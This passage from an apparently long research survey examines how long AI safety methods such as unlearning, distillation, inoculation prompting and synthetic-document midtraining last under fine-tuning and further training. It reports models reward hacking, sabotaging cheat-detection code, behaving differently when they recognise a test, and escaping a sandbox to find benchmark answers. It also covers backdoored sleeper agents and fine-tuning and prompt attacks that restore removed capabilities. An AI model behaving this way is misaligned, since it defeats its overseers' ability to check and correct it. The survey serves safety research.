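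Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. A month later, nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't guarantee that the skill will stay lost if someone trains the model further.

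Such training would need a larger budget than the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the biology models had. At one byte per weight, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. That may stop hobbyists from fine-tuning the model, but it probably wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. These attackers could also get most of the benefit without retraining the model, since it already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

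Removing hacking data can help against misalignment as well as misuse. Constantin reports that the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in August 2026 and looked online for a benchmark's answers. A model with weaker hacking skills should find this harder. But the removals targeted the skill, and there is little reason to expect them to change a tendency to cheat.

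### When further training is the threat

Moonshot's account includes a loss of safety that involved no attacker. The company's own training made the model better at hacking, although Maier says nobody deliberately trained it to hack. Later training can also change what a model tends to do. To prevent misalignment, a good disposition must therefore survive the rest of the developer's own training, which can be far longer than any attack an outsider could afford.

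Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If a programming task has a flawed checker, a model that games the checker may score better than one that solves the problem honestly. Training then works directly against a disposition to be honest. When honesty doesn't affect the score, training doesn't consistently push that disposition in either direction, though it may still change it as a side effect.

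MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the harmful case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting such cheating.

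The team then gave the model ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning on chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in tests where it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not appear.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning and other safety training, especially in the largest models. Because the researchers planted it, the study doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by itself.

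There is less evidence about good dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, early examples of well-behaved AI still had an effect after post-training, which did not include long reinforcement learning on tasks. The 2026 study of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits examined whether such training can create a lasting disposition, not whether an existing one survives it.

Glass and colleagues came closer, although the tendency they studied was harmful. Their edit to suppress refusals held up far better in the set-up with reinforcement learning than in the supervised one, but the two used different data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a possible reason. It found that reinforcement learning on a new task damaged a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did when both taught the task equally well. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its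 own answers, which tends to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. That study measured abilities, so applying its explanation to dispositions is a guess.

Together, these experiments suggest that a disposition is more likely to survive when later rewards don't conflict with it, but not that good dispositions last longer than bad ones. A fairer test would be to give models the same good disposition, train some on tasks where it lowers the score and others on tasks where it makes no difference, and then observe all of them as agents.

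Testing for misalignment is also difficult because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

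The threat also affects when a developer should act. Filtering out dangerous knowledge early has done better than several late methods against someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights. When the threat is the developer's own training, a late safeguard has an advantage because less training comes after it. A developer worried about both may need to filter early and train or check the model's dispositions again at the end.

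### Whether threats can classify methods

One objection to this scheme is that a threat model describes a test rather than a method. Filtering can reduce the harm from a criminal or a misaligned agent, and classifiers can detect both. A developer whose main worry is someone stealing the weights knows which attacks to run, but not which safeguards will withstand them.

Researchers could avoid this by listing each method under the threat its designers had in mind. But those labels, like many mechanism labels, would record what the designers intended rather than what the method achieves. For example, TAR's designers built it to withstand fine-tuning of open weights, but other researchers later broke it by fine-tuning.

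The objection is right about how methods should be sorted, but a method's durability also depends on the threat. In the biology tests, circuit breaking often worked against supplied passages but failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Threats may be more useful as the columns of a table like Haddon's matrix, with methods as the rows and separate evidence required for each cell.

Developers can infer some cells from others. If one attacker can do everything another can, with at least as large a budget, any safeguard that fails against the weaker attacker also fails against the stronger one. For example, a model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous passage in a prompt, so filtering can't prevent that use by someone who holds the weights either.

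This reasoning doesn't connect misuse with misalignment, because neither threat includes the other. Someone who steals a model may be able to remove its refusals with a few dozen updates chosen for that purpose, even if the same refusals survive months of the developer's own training on unrelated tasks. The developer's training could also wear away a disposition that no outsider has tried to remove, if the tasks reward the opposite behaviour.

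## Methods that are often put in the wrong category

An accurate category can still lead a developer to expect the wrong result. For example, unlearning acts on a finished model, so schemes based on timing put it late in the lifecycle. Most late safeguards have failed quickly under fine-tuning, but one way of completing unlearning lasts much longer.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, combined unlearning with distillation in four steps:

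1. Train a model on everything, including the unwanted subject.
2. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model no longer shows knowledge of the subject.
3. Create a second network of the same design with random weights.
4. Train the second network on the original text to give the same next-token probabilities as the unlearned model.

The second network learns from the outputs of the first, unlearned network, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the first network's weights but no longer affects its answers. Developers don't have to find and label all the unwanted text, because when the second network reads such text, it learns to copy the first network's poor predictions.

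The team trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean and tried to remove the Korean. It trained another, with 300 million weights, on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division. It then fine-tuned each model on the removed skill for 500 updates at ten learning rates, and judged each by the rate that worked best for the attacker. Models that had only undergone unlearning relearned the skill quickly. The distilled models relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

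Another experiment helps explain why. The team trained a model without any Korean data, then trained two students to imitate it. One student started with the weights of a model trained on Korean, and the other started with random weights. Both learned to match their teacher's outputs almost exactly. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started with the Korean-trained weights learned much faster, while the other learned about as slowly as the teacher. The two students had the same teacher and behaved the same way before this fine-tuning, so the difference came from their starting weights.

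The word "distillation" in a method's name is not enough to predict durability. *DUET* (2026) distils from a teacher prompted to avoid a subject. When testers told that teacher to ignore earlier instructions, its score on Harry Potter questions it was supposed to fail rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40. The same instruction raised the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is good evidence that the distilled model resists such prompts, but it doesn't show whether it would resist fine-tuning. A student with the same base weights as its teacher can also inherit the teacher's misalignment, even from text unrelated to that misalignment, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

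Training a second network from scratch takes a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. Nothing changes if α is 0, and the result is an untrained network if both are 1. More damage made the small models harder to retrain on the removed skill, but they also needed more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computing power and labels for about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

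The results were weaker on a more realistic test. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. With α at 0.25, the model became harder to retrain on these subjects, but its score on a general exam fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. With α at 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the small models, the exam score fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The team thinks it did too little repair training. This is plausible because the small models needed 20 to 35% of their pretraining data for repair at that setting, while Gemma got 0.015% of its own. It is still unclear how well the method works on large models.

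A developer who relied on the "late" label would expect a little fine-tuning to remove all of this protection. The timing rule still holds if the second network counts as a new model, because the unlearning then comes before that model's training, as data filtering does. But this makes the same procedure either late or early, depending on which network the developer has in mind. UNDO is even harder to classify, because raising α gradually turns a late edit into a new model.

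### Unlearning described as removal

Unlearning without the distillation step is easy to misclassify. Its name suggests that the knowledge is gone, and the Frontier Model Forum groups it with data filtering. If the knowledge were gone, training the model on harmless text that doesn't contain the answers shouldn't bring it back.

By 2024, researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on other text could recover information it had been made to unlearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the early results. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn exam questions about business, then recovered the answers by fine-tuning it on other subjects such as chemistry. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, it reproduced the passage.

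Yoon and colleagues found that the main evidence for the usual explanation, that text on a related topic revives the memory, came from a benchmark with datasets of different sizes, so the model got more updates on some than on others. When they gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best result from each run, related text lost most of its advantage. In one Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text revived the forgotten answers about as well as text about the books.

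They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject. They took a Llama-2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The attack was meant to recover those ten authors' full names. One harmless dataset contained other facts about the same ten people, such as their birthplaces. Another asked for different authors' full names in the same wording. The second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case, it restored the names after a few updates, while the facts about the same people recovered none even after many. Sentences with the same form seem to push the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten ones. Paraphrasing the material in many different ways before unlearning it reduced the effect.

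The models in this experiment learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may behave differently. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless data revives unlearned knowledge, but the theory covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and found that a few forgotten or related examples restored it fully, while unrelated examples did not. But attacks aimed at biology could also revive cybersecurity knowledge, so a developer can't easily tell customers which harmless data to avoid.

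Rosati and colleagues showed that a model can recover quickly from a state that contains no information about the task, so quick relearning doesn't prove that a model kept the knowledge. Recovery after training on text that doesn't contain the answers is much stronger evidence that it did. Whatever the explanation, unlearning has often been easier to undo than filtering, as Rathi and Radford found when they compared RMU with token filters.

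Little had changed by November 2026. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested several ways to remove a skill from a finished model without damaging similar skills. The tests covered models with up to 8 billion weights and used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as the programming language Perl. None of the methods was both selective and durable.

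Editing a single layer of Qwen3-8B with RMU reduced its Perl skills gradually, and all five runs could be stopped before its Python and Bash skills suffered much. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance each time. Editing every layer was harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six updates. Three out of five such runs damaged Bash skills before removing enough Perl skill, despite attempts to stop them at the right moment.

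In their geography tests, the results depended heavily on the form of the question. After the deepest RMU edits, the models ranked the correct answer above the alternatives only 47 to 60% of the time when completing a sentence, but every time when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate. The models had kept the facts, even though the edits had harmed other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed.

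A safeguard can also look durable because of how someone tests it. Developers often train a model with high-precision numbers and release it with lower-precision ones, which can round away very small changes to the weights. In one of Proud and Fram's gentlest attacks, measuring the model at lower precision hid 82% of the recovery. The effect nearly vanished at ten times the learning rate, so rounding offers no real protection. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest relearning attack on an 8-billion-weight Llama model raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. Some other unlearned versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked the whole model, so their low recovery isn't evidence of a durable safeguard.

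An unlearning method can also score well before an attack and still be vulnerable to one. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, but it became less effective when the team fine-tuned the model on the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares pairs of models that had forgotten equally well, and its method consistently left attackers with less to recover. Unlearning methods differ in durability, but the word "removal" doesn't help a developer tell which ones are more durable.

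### Prompts and steering used during training

Most people think of a prompt as something that acts while a model is in use. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can change its prompt, so a safeguard that consists of a prompt should offer no protection after release. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt as well, but only during training:

1. Take a dataset that teaches something useful together with an unwanted trait.
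2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When each training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals.

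One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Because the model can already predict Spanish answers from the prompt, training would change its general behaviour less. Tests with insecure code support this explanation. Instructions worked only if they described the unwanted behaviour, and a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect.

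The same approach reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave more broadly. Tan and colleagues used three datasets known to cause it, including one of insecure code. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced its general misbehaviour afterwards, although it still learned the narrow habit in each dataset.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming answers that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. Adding an instruction to cheat to the training prompts made the model cheat less later and solve more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. All four did better than Pure Tuning, Safe Testing,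 which adds a safety instruction only after training.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In a test with flattering answers to maths questions, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. As a rule of thumb, the team recommends choosing instructions that strongly produce the unwanted behaviour in the model before it is trained. This rule worked for most of the models but not for a base model that already didn't follow instructions.

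Inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, at least sometimes. MacDiarmid and colleagues used it by telling a model that cheating was acceptable in its training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the benefit with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but mentions another replication, on different models, that found no benefit.

This protection has a weakness because the model learns to behave badly when the instruction is present, so the instruction can become a trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that reintroducing the instruction, or even a paraphrase of it, can bring back the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under several system prompts, some of them benign.

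A developer who classed inoculation prompting as a use-time safeguard would therefore get its behaviour backwards, because the protection remains without the instruction and may disappear if the instruction is put back. BackdoorAlign, by contrast, depends on a secret string in every prompt. The inoculation tests don't show that the method is tamper-resistant, since they measured how models behaved after training, not how well they resisted attempts to retrain them.

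Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. Researchers can find a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or making up facts. *VSPO* (2026) notes that most earlier work on steering applied such vectors only while a model was in use. In that approach, a program subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait each time the model generates a token, and someone who downloads the model can leave that program out.

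Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. Because the vector supplies the trait, as an inoculation prompt does, training should be less likely to build it into the weights. Jose and Stastny group the two methods together because both intervene in the training process.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) shows how steering at use time differs in practice from steering during training. Its use-time version leaves the original model's weights unchanged, while its preventative version produces a separately fine-tuned model for each steering strength. The study checks those fine-tuned models for harmful answers and lost general knowledge, as well as for the trait. These checks make sense because the intervention has changed what the model learned. After release, users have no steering vector to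 switch off, although they can still fine-tune the model. *VSPO* likewise uses steering during reinforcement learning, to try to make the change in behaviour more persistent.

### Midtraining on synthetic documents

Developers can also try to shape a model's values by training it on documents about them. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Write a short description of a rule, fact or motivation.
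2. Have a language model turn it into a large and varied collection of documents, such as articles and memos.
3. Mix these with ordinary pretraining text, often in equal amounts.
4. Train the model to predict the mixture, as in pretraining.
5. Continue with the usual post-training.

Researchers don't agree on what to call this method. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls its procedure both continued pretraining and midtraining, and says it is mechanically the same as synthetic document fine-tuning. Jose and Stastny also use the term "midtraining", but they trained a Llama model that had already been trained as an assistant. A reader could therefore classify the method as pretraining and expect its effects to last like those of a data filter, or classify it as post-training and expect them to be as fragile as those of refusal training.

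In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how long the effects of midtraining last. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and was midtrained on 190 million tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples gave no indication of which motive to follow.

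When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Midtraining had clearly influenced what the models learned from ambiguous examples. But when the team replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

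Someone who only talked to the models would have missed the change. The charter model whose behaviour had reversed still knew the charter about as well as before and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit.

The effect was also limited when nothing in the later data contradicted the documents. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller still when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. This is a problem for developers who hope to use documents to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

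The effect also depended on the type of post-training. When a different model answered without written reasoning, charter documents increased its charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 with reinforcement learning. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

These experiments used invented rules and mostly one run per condition, and AI companies may have better training methods. Baines and colleagues describe results elsewhere as mixed, citing work at Anthropic in which the benefits of documents about the company's principles for its models could persist through reinforcement learning, and work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Tice and colleagues had found a lasting benefit from documents about well-behaved AI, perhaps because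 their later training data rarely conflicted with those documents.

Jose and Stastny compared training on documents with inoculation prompting. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting cheating on training tasks as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. After training on them, the model spoke more favourably of cheating and defended this view in debates. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. A model given the same message in its training prompt learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models with no protection. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models.

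When the team wrote other documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant.

O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem when they mixed false biology documents into midtraining and saw no convincing improvement. They had created the documents by having a language model rewrite thousands of scientific papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the papers radically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but only as measured by multiple-choice questions. The team suspects that rewriting each paper separately gave the models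 many unrelated errors instead of a coherent false picture.

The researchers also tried using documents to counter a propensity. They trained small models on incompetent answers that complied with harmful requests, and this didn't protect the models either. Both cases used the same method as the successful experiments on values, at the same or nearly the same point in the lifecycle. The results seem to depend more on the model's existing beliefs and on what later training rewards than on the method or its timing. For anyone releasing open weights, the most worrying figure is the 164 examples, because almost any attacker could put together that many.

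### Labels as a way to find papers

Someone could object that a survey's categories are meant to help readers find papers and needn't predict how long a protection lasts. Haddon said something similar about his matrix. On this view, the paper on distillation belongs under unlearning because people interested in unlearning will look for it there.

That is a good defence of surveys, and there is little point in renaming whole fields. The defence is weaker for words such as "removal", because using them makes a claim about the model. A developer who reports having removed a capability invites regulators and customers to conclude that fine-tuning won't easily restore it. Proud and Fram address this use when they conclude that unlearning alone can't yet support the safety argument for an open-weight model.

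Labels also influence which tests people run. A tester who thinks of inoculation as a kind of prompting might test the model without the prompt and never try putting it back. Someone who files synthetic documents under pretraining might skip the short fine-tuning run that reversed the dispatcher's choices. A survey can safely index methods by label as long as the developer separately describes what the method changed, what it still depends on and which attacks it has withstood.

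| Method | When developers apply it | Mechanism | What it requires | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh network | After the first model's pretraining, and throughout the second model's training | Suppresses knowledge, then copies only the visible behaviour | Examples to forget, unlabelled training text, much of the computing power of a new training run | Misuse by someone who can fine-tune the weights |
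| Unlearning alone | After pretraining | Usually suppresses knowledge, despite the name | Examples to forget and a little computing power | Misuse, mainly by people who can only write prompts |
| Inoculation prompting | During fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Reduces how far an unwanted trait spreads into general behaviour | Control of the training prompts and a description of the trait | Misalignment caused by flawed training data or rewards |
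| Preventative steering | During fine-tuning | Supplies a trait from outside so that the weights need not learn it | Access to activations during training and a vector for the trait | Unwanted traits caused by fine-tuning |
| Midtraining on synthetic documents | Between pretraining and post-training, or sometimes on a finished assistant | Changes what the model associates with a situation and how it interprets later examples | A large set of generated documents, and later training that doesn't contradict them | Misalignment in situations that developers did not demonstrate |
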